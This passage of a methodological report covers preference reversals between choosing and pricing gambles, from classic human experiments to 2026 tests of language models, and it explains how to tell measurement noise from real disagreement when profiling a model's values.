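In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They made each choice and set each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise the student played it. The students' best strategy was to name what the bet was worth to them, because a higher price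 only risked missing a good offer and a lower one only risked selling too cheaply.

Students may still not behave like people who gamble by choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas and reported the results in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972, published in a journal in 1973). A professional dealer ran the game, and players bought their own chips. Forty-four people, seven of them dealers, completed 53 games of one to four hours each. The largest loss was $82.75.

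The table gives the rates for bets with a positive average payoff. The reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted was far more common than the opposite one in every experiment, though the difference was least clear with buying prices.

| Experiment | Price | Stakes | $-bet priced higher, after choosing the P-bet | P-bet priced higher, after choosing the $-bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
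| Second (1971) | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third (1971) | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas | Selling | Real | 81% | 10% |

The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, each the mirror image of a favourable one. Here the $-bet has the large loss, so if sums of money dominate prices, people should pay too much to get rid of it, and they did. When players had chosen the $-bet as the less bad of the two, they later priced it as the worse one 76% of the time, compared with about 20% for the opposite reversal. This counts against the idea that players set high prices because they hoped to profit or wanted to keep playing, since both motives would have made them less willing to pay to avoid a bad bet. The result is less secure than the one for favourable bets because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly because players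 had treated one bet as worth having and the other as worth avoiding.

Someone who chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the other can in principle lose money without ever playing a bet. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had chosen a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points three times (with small losses otherwise). He finally priced the first bet at 400 points and the second at 550. Someone could sell him the second bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the first, which he prefers, and then buy the first from him for 400. He would have lost 150 points and own neither bet, and the same trades could be repeated.

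The experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 students in the third experiment and explained the inconsistency to them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more after hearing how a "money pump" works. The other two insisted that all their answers reflected their true feelings. Most of the students interviewed didn't want to defend both rankings once they saw them side by side, but the interviewer was pressing them to change.

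Lichtenstein and Slovic found that careless answers alone could not explain their results under a simple model of error. The model assumes that each person has one true ranking of the bets and sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If p is the probability that a person truly prefers the P-bet, the three experiments require p(1 − p) to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it cannot exceed 0.25. However, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that the overall rates in most reversal experiments are compatible with stable preferences if people can differ in both their tastes and their errors.

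### An attempt to explain reversals away

Economists had reason to hope that better experiments would eliminate the effect. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) said they had designed theirs "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible explanations for the effect, including that participants had too little at stake, misunderstood the task, bargained by habit when they heard the word "selling", or distrusted the experimenters for being psychologists.

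Grether and Plott paid one group according to the outcomes of their decisions and another group a fixed sum. They let participants say that they didn't care which bet they got, and in a further experiment they asked some participants to name a sum worth as much as the bet, without mentioning a sale. Reversals persisted throughout and were more common in the group with money at stake. Later work has questioned the comparison between the two groups, because the usual measure counts reversals as a share of P-bet choices. If people sometimes err, this share can rise when fewer of them prefer the P-bet, even if they price the bets no less accurately.

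Collins and James (2015) credit a 1996 experiment by Cox and Grether with making reversals less frequent. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, reversals in the two directions have become about equally common, as one would expect from random error. Experiencing the consequences therefore seems to help more than high stakes do. A language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation gets no such experience.

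### Circular choices or wrong prices

A reversal could arise in two ways. The person might state prices that they wouldn't stand by in a choice. Or the prices might match the person's choices, but the choices might be circular, so that the person prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to some sum of money, and that same sum to the P-bet. Such preferences are intransitive, and some economists developed theories that allow them.

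Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated these explanations by adding a sure sum between the two prices. In the example at the start of this section, with prices of $7 and $12, the sum could be $9. The person also chooses between the $9 and each bet. Someone who really values the $-bet at $12 and the P-bet at $7 would choose the $-bet over $9, and $9 over the P-bet.

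| $9 or the P-bet? | $9 or the $-bet? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $-bet | Prices right, choices circular | 10.0% |
| $9 | $9 | $-bet priced too high | 65.5% |
| P-bet | $-bet | P-bet priced too low | 6.1% |
| P-bet | $9 | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

Nine in ten reversals therefore involved a price that contradicted the person's own choices, usually because the person had priced the $-bet too high.

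Some theorists had also objected to the procedure with random offers, because it guarantees honest prices only if people obey expected utility theory. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided this problem by using the prices only to decide which of the two bets a participant would play. Only the order of the prices then affected the outcome, and participants still reversed their preferences.

This test uses choices as the standard for judging prices. It shows that people wouldn't exchange the $-bet for the sum they had named, but not that choices reveal what people truly want. Some psychologists conclude instead that people construct a preference when they are asked for one.

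### Why a price question favours the large prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic's original explanation was that people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards for everything else, but not far enough. A 99% chance of $4 needs almost no adjustment, but a 33% chance of $16 needs a lot, so adjusting too little leaves the second bet's price much too high. One student justified a price by saying that it was less than half the prize, although the chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

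In their Las Vegas report, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed more generally that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer, an idea researchers now call scale compatibility. When someone prices a bet, the prize is already in dollars, but the probability has to be converted. They suggested that this could also happen outside gambling. A used-car buyer who has to name an offer might give too much weight to the asking price and too little to the car's condition.

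The second experiment from 1971 supports this idea. Its 49 pairs of bets varied in both the prizes and the possible losses. When the gap between the prizes was bigger, more people put a higher price on the $-bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the gap had no effect on which bet they chose (−0.03). Losses affected the choices but not the prices. People chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet had the larger loss, and 34% when the P-bet did. Someone with a single set of preferences would not normally respond to one feature only when choosing and to the other only when pricing.

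Contingent weighting is the broader theory that the weight people give to each feature depends on the task. A simple formula shows how little the weights need to change to produce a reversal. Suppose a bet's value is its prize multiplied by the probability of winning, with the probability raised to some power. A power of 1 gives the ordinary average of $8 for both bets in the opening example. Suppose, for illustration, that the power is 1.2 when people choose between the bets, so that probability matters more, and 0.8 when they price them.

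| Bet | Value when choosing | Value when pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $10 | $7.65 | $8.37 |
| 20% chance of $40 | $5.80 | $11.04 |

The person chooses the P-bet but puts a higher price on the $-bet. Most of the pricing error is in the $-bet, much as Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found. The example shows why researchers use pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. The P-bet is four times as likely to win and the $-bet's prize is four times as large, so the two advantages cancel and even a slight change in emphasis decides which one ranks higher. If the $-bet's prize were $200, the person would favour it in both tasks.

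Scale compatibility also predicts reversals outside lotteries. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found them with delayed payments, where people chose a smaller, sooner sum but put a higher price on a larger, later one. Gambles with prizes other than money, such as meals or cinema tickets, should produce fewer reversals because the prize and the price are no longer in the same units, and experiments have found that they do. An eye-tracking study also suggests that the task influences whether people attend to probabilities or amounts.

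The same distortion could affect a profile of a model's values based on the prices it gives. If a researcher asks a model how much a user should pay to keep their data private, any sum mentioned in the question is in the same units as the answer, but the harm from a leak is not. The model could then appear to give money more weight than it does when choosing between two courses of action.

### The reversal experiment on four language models

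A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested four language models for the same reversal: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each was tested at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The experiment used 28 pairs of a P-bet and a $-bet, some with nearly equal average payoffs and others with a modest advantage for one of the bets. Eight more pairs, in which one gamble was plainly better than the other, checked basic competence.

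For each pair, the experimenter asked three questions in separate conversations: which gamble the model preferred, its selling price for the P-bet, and its selling price for the $-bet. Each question came in three formats: one gave probabilities as decimals, one gave them as fractions, and one described the gambles as the model's property. The experimenter repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 25,920 calls (36 pairs × 3 questions × 3 formats × 4 models × 2 settings × 10 repetitions).

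Since no conversation contained both a choice and a price, the experimenter had to compare rates. Let c be the share of choices that favour the P-bet, and q the probability that a randomly drawn price for the P-bet is higher than a randomly drawn price for the $-bet, with ties counting as half. The inconsistency rate is then c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q. The first term is the rate of the classic reversal, and the second is the rate of the opposite one. If a model chooses the P-bet 80% of the time but prices it higher 35% of the time, the inconsistency rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

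Part of that 0.59 could come from matching choices and prices at random. A model might favour the P-bet in both choice and pricing on some runs and the $-bet in both on others, and random matching would pair answers from different runs. But the share of pairs that disagree must be at least the gap between c and q, however the answers are matched. If 80 of 100 choices favour the P-bet and only 35 of 100 price comparisons do, at least 45 pairs must disagree.

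The results for the main format, with decimals, were as follows.

| Averaged over the four models | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| P-bet chosen, $-bet priced higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| $-bet chosen, P-bet priced higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Minimum under any matching | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Coin tosses would produce a reversal rate at least as high as 48.4%, but they would produce as many reversals one way as the other. Here the classic kind was about four times as common, which is the main evidence that the reversals were systematic. The models also made few errors when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles competently when they didn't have to trade off probability against prize.

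More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in every model, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. The total fell by almost 18 points, but the minimum fell by only 7. Most of the improvement therefore came from less variable answers, and the systematic gap between choosing and pricing mostly remained. The minimum is somewhat too high, because with only ten answers per question, two rates that are really equal will seldom be measured as exactly equal.

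The experimenter acknowledges that the classic studies found inconsistency within one person, whereas the model calls here were made in separate sessions. Putting the choice and the prices in one conversation would match those studies more closely, but a model that could see its earlier answer might adjust its price to be consistent. The reasoning settings also change several things at once. At the highest setting, the visible answers were about ten times as long on average, though Gemini improved even as its answers became slightly shorter.

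Models may also reproduce the human pattern because their training data includes decades of published research on preference reversals. Unfamiliar gambles or an invented bias would help to test this. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offers a design that uses an invented bias. It tells models that people irrationally prefer one of two fictional currencies of equal value, then gives them lotteries to see whether they adopt the preference.

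Whatever causes these reversals, they matter to anyone who uses one model both to recommend options and to set prices or bids. A recommendation and a price or bid can each look sensible alone but imply opposite priorities, so the developer has to test them together.

### Calculation, ties and wording

Other recent experiments suggest that many newer models avoid inconsistency by calculating average payoffs. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, behaved much like an agent that always takes the higher average payoff, and their choices hardly changed with the order of the gambles or with wording about gains or losses. Both affected the conversational models' choices, and the wording affected them more than it affected people's. Comparisons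 between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, show that wording can have a large effect when models answer without reasoning. In one scenario, the choice is between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The loss version has the same facts but describes the certain option as 400 people dying. Across four such scenarios, the loss wording lowered the share of choices for the certain option by 27 to 79 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick's share fell from 84% to 5%.

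The models could also read up to four cards with further details before choosing. Reading the cards reduced GPT-4.1's gap from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's gap was 60 points with no cards and 66 with four. Most of the cards gave reasons against the risky option, so the smaller gaps may partly reflect a stronger case for the safer option rather than reduced sensitivity to wording.

Framing also affects advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), stating the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the category of a model's recommendation in about 37% of matched cases, and more conversational prompts barely reduced this. Framing shifted the models' risk judgments most when the chance of a good outcome was 20%, and least when it was 80%. Chandramouli and Gernand note that most of the changes in advice were to or from an uncertain answer rather than direct reversals.

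The trend towards calculation is clearest in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure sum of between 5 and 15 tokens, and estimated the sum at which each model switched. For OpenAI's full-size models, this switching point rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, close to the gamble's average of 10. For most of the newest models, it hardly changed with the presentation. The exception was Claude Opus 5, whose switching point differed by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure sums together or one at a time.

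These models may still price gambles inconsistently. Mikaelson and colleagues inferred the values from choices and never asked for a price. They also used only gambles with even odds, whereas the classic reversal needs a small chance of a large prize.

Calculation also can't settle a choice between options with equal averages. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models take a gamble instead of a sure sum or outcome, depending on which has the higher average. In the main task, GPT-5-nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time when its average was higher and 0.2% when it was lower. When the averages were equal, GPT-5-nano took the gamble only 14% of the time, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash took it a little over a quarter of the time. The models apparently compare the averages and, if they are equal, tend to choose the sure option.

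This habit could account for some of the reversals in the four-model experiment. Suppose a model always chooses the P-bet in the opening example but prices both bets at exactly $8. Its c is 1, and because tied prices count as half, its q is 0.5. The inconsistency rate is then 0.5, the minimum is also 0.5, and all of the inconsistency counts as the classic reversal, although the model hasn't overpriced anything. The experimenter treated prices within 25 cents of each other as ties, so nearly equal prices would have the same effect. The habit can't explain cases where a model put a clearly higher price on the $-bet, or chose against a clear difference in average payoff.

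The sure-sum test would distinguish tie-breaking from mispricing in models, as it distinguished circular choices from mispricing in people. If a model prices the $-bet at $12 and then swaps it for $9, it has overpriced the bet. But a model that prices both bets at $8 and chooses the P-bet has shown at most a slight preference for safety, which a forced choice can make look firm.

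## How to tell noise from real disagreement

Two methods can disagree because they measure different things, or because one of them gives very different results each time it is repeated. More data will fix the second problem but not the first.

### What noise does to a correlation

Suppose that two questionnaires measure exactly the same attitude, but people answer both a little carelessly. A cautious person will sometimes look bold on one and not on the other. The slips on one questionnaire have nothing to do with the slips on the other, so they scatter the scores and pull the correlation below 1. Psychologists call this attenuation, and the formula for it goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904:

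observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variance between respondents that would reappear in a second measurement. If it is 0.25, three quarters of the variance is noise. That noise makes the total variance of the scores four times as large, which doubles their standard deviation and halves their correlation with any other measure.

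Bagaïni and colleagues, for example, report reliabilities of 0.61 for self-reported propensity and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, and a correlation of about 0.1 between the two. Measures with those reliabilities would correlate at only 0.39 (the square root of 0.61 × 0.25) even if they tracked exactly the same thing. Dividing 0.1 by 0.39 corrects for this noise and gives a correlation of about 0.26. Noise therefore explains part of the gap, but a true correlation of 0.26 would still mean that self-reports and tasks mostly measure different things.

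One unreliable measure is enough to limit the correlations a study can find. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.40. Its correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63.

Averaging repeated measurements often works better than correcting the result afterwards. If one measurement has reliability ρ, the average of K measurements has reliability Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ). A reliability of 0.25 rises to 0.57 with four measurements, 0.77 with ten and 0.91 with thirty, which is an easy number to collect from a model.

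The correction can also go wrong. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) shows this with two scores for how hard a training image is for a model to learn. Li and Ni correlated the scores within each of 100 classes of images and applied Spearman's formula. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible for a correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by a number that small can give a huge result. Li and Ni recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of each one's confidence interval, which keeps the correction small.

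The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If both measures come from the same run, the same chance factors may affect both and make the observed correlation too high. In a study of values, this could happen if a model rated honesty and then chose between honesty and privacy in the same conversation, so it is safer to collect the two answers in separate conversations.

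Correcting a correlation for unreliability doesn't make it more certain. Contreras compared 25 models' descriptions of their own verbosity with human readers' ratings and found a correlation of 0.40, which rose to 0.71 after correction. But the 95% confidence interval for the original correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Scaling both ends by the same factor gives roughly −0.3 to 1.2, a range that includes everything from a modest negative relationship to a perfect positive one.

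### Correcting with repeated measurements

Economists now often use a method from *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019). The researcher measures each attitude twice with the same method, for example with two similar lists of gambles. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, anything the measurements have in common must come from the attitude itself. Their covariance then estimates how much people really differ, and the researcher can use it to calculate a correlation in place of the variance, which noise inflates. In practice, the researcher runs a regression that uses each measurement in turn as an "instrument" for the other, without having to treat either as the accurate one.

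Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv applied the method to four measures of attitude to risk in 819 students. Three were tasks involving gambles or investments, and the fourth was the general survey question about willingness to take risks. Correlations between the measures ranged from 0.13 to 0.47 before correcting for measurement error and from 0.19 to 0.71 after. They also replicated three classic experiments, and the results changed substantially once they allowed for measurement error. They warn that researchers who ignore this error may mistake a known phenomenon, badly measured, for a new one.

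*The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with 4,282 Dutch adults, using four tasks with real payments and four survey questions.

| Pairs compared | Uncorrected correlations | Corrected correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Two paid tasks | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.88 |
| Two survey questions | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
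| A paid task and a survey question | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

If noise explained all the disagreement, the corrected correlations would all be close to 1. Some correlations between methods of the same kind are close to 1, so much of the apparent disagreement between those methods was noise. The correction makes little difference to the correlations between tasks and survey questions.

Bokern and colleagues also had official records of participants' savings, investments, debts and self-employment, which most studies of risk lack. They combined these with survey answers about following COVID-19 advice to measure seven kinds of behaviour. Each survey question about risk was significantly related to at least six of the seven, and each paid task to at most three. Removing the noise made the estimated relationships larger but hardly changed which ones were significant, so noise alone doesn't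 explain the tasks' poor record at predicting behaviour either.

Repeated measurement removes only the errors that change from one occasion to the next. If someone misreads a task the same way each time, the misreading remains in the measurement of their attitude.

### Errors built into the task

Some errors come from the design of a task and would affect even a respondent who never made a mistake. Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022), in *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, looked for them by simulation. They first gave three tasks to 1,601 members of a Dutch pension fund for the construction industry. In one task, members picked one of four pensions, each with equal chances of a higher and a lower payment. In another, they made five choices between a riskier and a safer pension, with each pair depending on their earlier answers. In the third, they divided €10,000 between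 an earlier and a later payment at various interest rates.

The median estimates of risk aversion on the three tasks were 3.11, 5.55 and 0.23, where 0 is risk neutral. Members' rankings on the first two tasks correlated at 0.46, but neither ranking correlated with the third (0.01 in both cases).

Goossens and colleagues then created 10,000 virtual people, gave each a known level of risk aversion, and calculated how they would answer. The average true level was 4.29. When the virtual people followed their preferences exactly, the second and third tasks recovered averages of 4.27 and 4.38, but the first task gave 2.57. The first task offers only four pensions, so it can't distinguish a fairly cautious person from an extremely cautious one and assigns both the same moderate figure, no matter how many times it is repeated.

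Coarse tasks can't explain the whole disagreement, however. Goossens and colleagues counted overlaps much as Holzmeister and Stefan had, comparing the first task with each of the other two, so a person could score from 0 to 2. Simulated people who made no errors averaged 1.97, while real people averaged 0.63. The simulation came close to the real average only when at least half of the answers to each task were random. The simulated average was 0.90 with half of the answers random and 0.49 with all of them random. Goossens and colleagues therefore suggest that many participants were confused or didn't know what they preferred.

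Random answers could produce this much inconsistency, but so could people who truly had a different attitude in each task. Members typically said they were "sure" of their answers to all three tasks, and leaving out those who had rushed hardly changed the results. In the simulation with half the answers random, the third task's estimates varied far more than the real ones (a standard deviation of 8.45, compared with 1.70). The third task also involves no gamble, because both payments are certain. Its estimate of risk aversion comes from how people spread money over time, using a formula that treats the two as the same thing. Its results may not correlate with the others because risk aversion and the way people spread money over time are different things.

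A profile of a model's values can have the same kind of built-in error. If a model always gives honesty, privacy and care the top rating on a five-point scale, the ratings will look perfectly reliable but won't show whether the model values one more than another.

### Why stable preferences can give unequal rates

Researchers usually test whether people's choices and prices reflect the same preferences by checking whether the share who choose the safer option equals the share who put a higher price on it. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that noise can make these shares differ even if nobody's preferences change.

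Suppose a gamble is worth $10 to someone. When choosing between it and a sure $12, they act as if the gamble were worth $10 plus or minus a random error, and they take the $12 if that total is below $12. When pricing the gamble, they state $10 plus or minus a different random error. Both errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $4 for choices and $2 for prices.

| Sure sum on offer | How often they choose the sure sum | How often they price the gamble below it |
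|---|---|---|
| $12 | 69% | 84% |
| $8 | 31% | 16% |

This person looks more cautious when pricing if $12 is on offer, but more cautious when choosing if $8 is on offer. Their preference is the same in both cases, and the two rates differ only because their choices are noisier than their prices.

The two rates must be on the same side of 50%. If the sure sum really is better for this person, and errors are equally likely in either direction, the correct answer will be more common than the wrong one, however large the errors are. This holds for both choices and prices, so both rates must be above 50%, or both below it if the gamble is better. O'Donoghue and colleagues derive this condition from symmetric noise, but a median error of zero in both tasks is enough.

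A group of people doesn't have to meet this condition. Suppose 64% of a group prefer the P-bet, choose it 98% of the time, and price it higher 53% of the time. The other 36% prefer the $-bet, but choose the P-bet 48% of the time and price the P-bet higher 3% of the time. Each person's two rates are on the same side of 50%. Yet the group chooses the P-bet 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, which looks like a clear reversal. If we assume only that each person's noise is symmetric, a group's two rates can differ by up to 50 percentage points.

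This example is contrived, because the people who prefer the P-bet choose carefully and price carelessly, while everyone else does the opposite. Assuming that errors are unrelated to preferences would rule it out. The strength of the evidence against stable preferences therefore depends on what else one assumes.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested several sets of assumptions on two collections of data. One contained 323 experiments from earlier research, nearly all on preference reversals. The other contained 424 experiments from two recent studies in which the same people both chose between options and priced them. In 72% of the first collection and 80% of the second, the safer option did better when people chose than when they priced, as the classic studies predict. The table shows how many experiments were statistically incompatible with stable preferences under each set of assumptions.

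| Assumptions in addition to stable preferences | 323 earlier experiments | 424 recent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and prices are equally noisy | 67% | 55% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences, and preferences are symmetric | 20% | 12% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Noise is symmetric | 3% | 0% |

The first row shows the traditional test. Without its strict assumption about noise, most of the evidence against stability disappears. But the other tests could easily miss real instability, because even the strictest of them accepts half of all possible combinations of the two rates.

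The 424 recent experiments allow a stronger test because they link each person's choices to the same person's prices. They form 84 groupings, each with one pricing question, four or six related choices, and about 815 people on average. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that tastes and errors follow bell curves, then estimated the average preference behind the choices and the average preference behind the prices. The two differed significantly in 77% of the groupings with one estimation method and 82% with another. Preferences therefore looked unstable once each person's answers were linked, even though the same data had looked stable in total.

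The differences had no common direction. Choices were more cautious than prices in 54% of the groupings by the first method and 48% by the second. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome gamble, but prices tended to be more cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. Comparisons between two gambles showed no clear tendency. These results are hard to reconcile with the usual view that choosing makes people more cautious than pricing.

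A rejection can also mean that one of the other assumptions is wrong. The prices in these studies were somewhat lopsided, with a median $2.77 above the mean, which doesn't fit a bell curve and may account for some of the rejections. The preferences underlying choices and prices were still related. In the middle half of the groupings, their correlation was at least 0.31 to 0.42, even before any allowance for noise. Choices appeared to be about twice as variable as prices, which is a reason not to treat choices automatically as the standard for judging other methods.

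### Testing one model directly

O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that experiments almost never collect enough repeated answers from one person to test the same-side condition directly. Repeated answers are easy to collect from a language model by asking the same question in fresh conversations.

In the earlier example of a reversal, the model chose the P-bet at a rate of 0.80 but priced it higher at a rate of 0.35. Because these rates are on opposite sides of one half, a group of people could produce them, but a single respondent with a stable preference and symmetric noise could not, however noisy the answers. Applying this condition to a language model is this report's own extension of the work by O'Donoghue and colleagues.

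The two rates also have to be far enough from one half to rule out chance. With 100 choices and 100 separate pairs of prices, 0.80 is 7.5 standard errors above one half and 0.35 is 3.1 below it. The test that O'Donoghue and colleagues use requires both to be at least 1.645 standard errors away, so both pass easily. With ten of each, 0.35 would be only about one standard error below one half, and the result would be inconclusive. A rate of 0.35 would pass only with at least 28 pairs of prices.

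The assumption of symmetric noise may not hold for a model. If a model usually picks whichever option comes first, and the P-bet always comes first, its errors all favor the P-bet and could produce the 80% without any preference for it. Pricing errors can also lean one way, for example if a model sometimes just repeats the prize as its price. A violation therefore shows that the two methods differ by more than symmetric noise, but the cause could be either a shift in preference or a consistent bias in one of the methods.

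The test also has to use a single pair of options in a single wording. If it averages over many gambles, or over many phrasings that each affect the answer differently, one respondent's results become something like a group's, and the 50-point allowance applies again.

O'Donoghue and colleagues note that their results hold for any two options that people can both choose between and value, so the condition can also be used for an AI system's values. Suppose a model picks honesty over privacy in 70% of forced choices, but when it rates each value in separate conversations and the ratings are paired at random, privacy is rated higher in 65% of pairs. Random error is then unlikely to explain the disagreement, though the two questions may not measure the same thing.

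### Repeating, reordering and rewording

Before comparing two methods, a researcher needs to know how much each method's results vary for irrelevant reasons. Li and Ni suggest deciding in advance which features of a test are irrelevant. They treat a feature as noise and average over it if it isn't part of the reported result's description, as is often the case with the exact wording or the order of the options. When a feature is part of the description, as in "accuracy with two worked examples", they report a separate result for each setting.

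Averaging results without first separating noise from real disagreement can hide the disagreement. On a set of science questions, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and conceals the reversal. Researchers building a value profile should likewise check whether ratings and forced choices agree before averaging them.

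Exact repeats of each question give a baseline for the other checks. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), a forced-choice study of eight models' values, repeated some of its scenarios after three or four weeks to get this baseline. If a model gives the same answer to an exact repeat but changes it when the story around the question changes, it is sensitive to framing. If its answers to exact repeats differ, they are unstable even without a change in framing. At a temperature of zero, exact repeats are uninformative, and only changing the prompt can show how fragile an answer is.

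The next step is paraphrasing, and *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) is a good example of how to do it. It gave three leading models medical dilemmas and reworded the phrases that carried the competing values, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. On average, the models departed from their usual decision in fewer than 9% of trials, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. Decisions changed far more often when the rewording reversed the ethical point of the case. Testing this reversal matters because a model that ignored the text would also be unaffected by paraphrase.

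A model's answers can be stable under one elicitation method but not under another. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that prompt wording moderately affected models' reports of their own values but had little effect on their decisions in scenarios. Some of the disagreement between self-reports and scenario decisions could therefore come from the wording of the self-report questions.

Reversing the order of the answer options can expose problems that paraphrasing misses. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models tests of sexism, racism and moral attitudes. Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people do, but their answers changed a great deal when the options appeared in reverse order. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found an extreme case in OLMo-3 7B Instruct, a small open model. The study scored how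 the model responded to a user's stated opinion on each question. The scores agreed closely between two wordings of the opinion (0.92) but not at all between two orders of the answers (−0.01).

An average can hide this sort of problem because shifts in opposite directions on different questions cancel out. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, compared models' average scores before and after reversing the response options. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.93 for closed questions and 0.73 for open ones, and the average score moved by only 0.03. This is good evidence that the benchmark's ranking of models is fairly robust, but a model's answer to a particular question could still depend on the order of the options.

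Averaging over both orders of the options is the right way to cancel a preference for one position, but studies should also report the results for each order. A model that always picks the first option will choose honesty over privacy exactly half the time. On average it looks indifferent between the two values, although it may not have compared them at all.

Finally, a profile should include the number of missing answers, whether the model refused or its reply didn't fit the required format. Contreras could use 99.96% of more than 258,000 responses, so the gaps hardly mattered, but in other cases they could decide the result. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions that set honesty against privacy and chooses honesty in 36. That is 60% of its answers, but the rate across all 100 questions could be anywhere from 36% to 76%, depending on how it would have answered the other 40, so readers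 couldn't tell which value it puts first.

### How many models a comparison needs

Thousands of answers can measure each model's position precisely, but the precision of a correlation across models depends mainly on the number of models. The usual approximation converts the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With 25 models and a correlation of 0.3, the converted value is 0.31 and the standard error is 0.21. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the two methods could be unrelated or could agree fairly well.

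Once each model's score is precise, running every model 30 times doesn't narrow the correlation's confidence interval much. For a correlation of 0.3, treating 25 models with 30 runs each as 750 independent respondents would give a misleadingly narrow interval, from 0.23 to 0.36. Contreras avoided this mistake by weighting the runs so that each model counted once. At this correlation, it takes at least 44 models for the interval to exclude zero. Stronger agreement is easier to establish. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.8 has an interval from about 0.6 to 0.9.

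Contreras tested 25 models from 17 developers. Models from the same developer are likely to share training data and methods, so the 25 may amount to fewer independent cases. Contreras therefore repeated the analysis leaving out one developer at a time, to check whether a correlation depended on a single developer's models.

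## Comparing ratings, choices and free text on the same model

Suppose ratings and free text correlate at 0.3 on honesty across many models. That correlation alone doesn't show whether both methods partly measure honesty, because the models that score high on honesty in one method may score high on every value in the other. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to measure several values with each method and compare all the correlations.

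### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed arranging the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix, where a trait is the thing being measured (here, a value). They wanted measurements of the same trait by different methods to correlate well above zero, which is called convergent validity. They also wanted these correlations to be higher than those between different traits, whether measured by the same method or by different ones. This is called discriminant validity, and it shows that a measure of honesty distinguishes honesty from privacy.

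The following invented matrix shows correlations across models for three values, each measured by ratings and by free text. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| Invented data | Honesty, ratings | Privacy, ratings | Care, ratings | Honesty, text | Privacy, text | Care, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, ratings | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Privacy, ratings | 0.60 | (0.80) | | | | |
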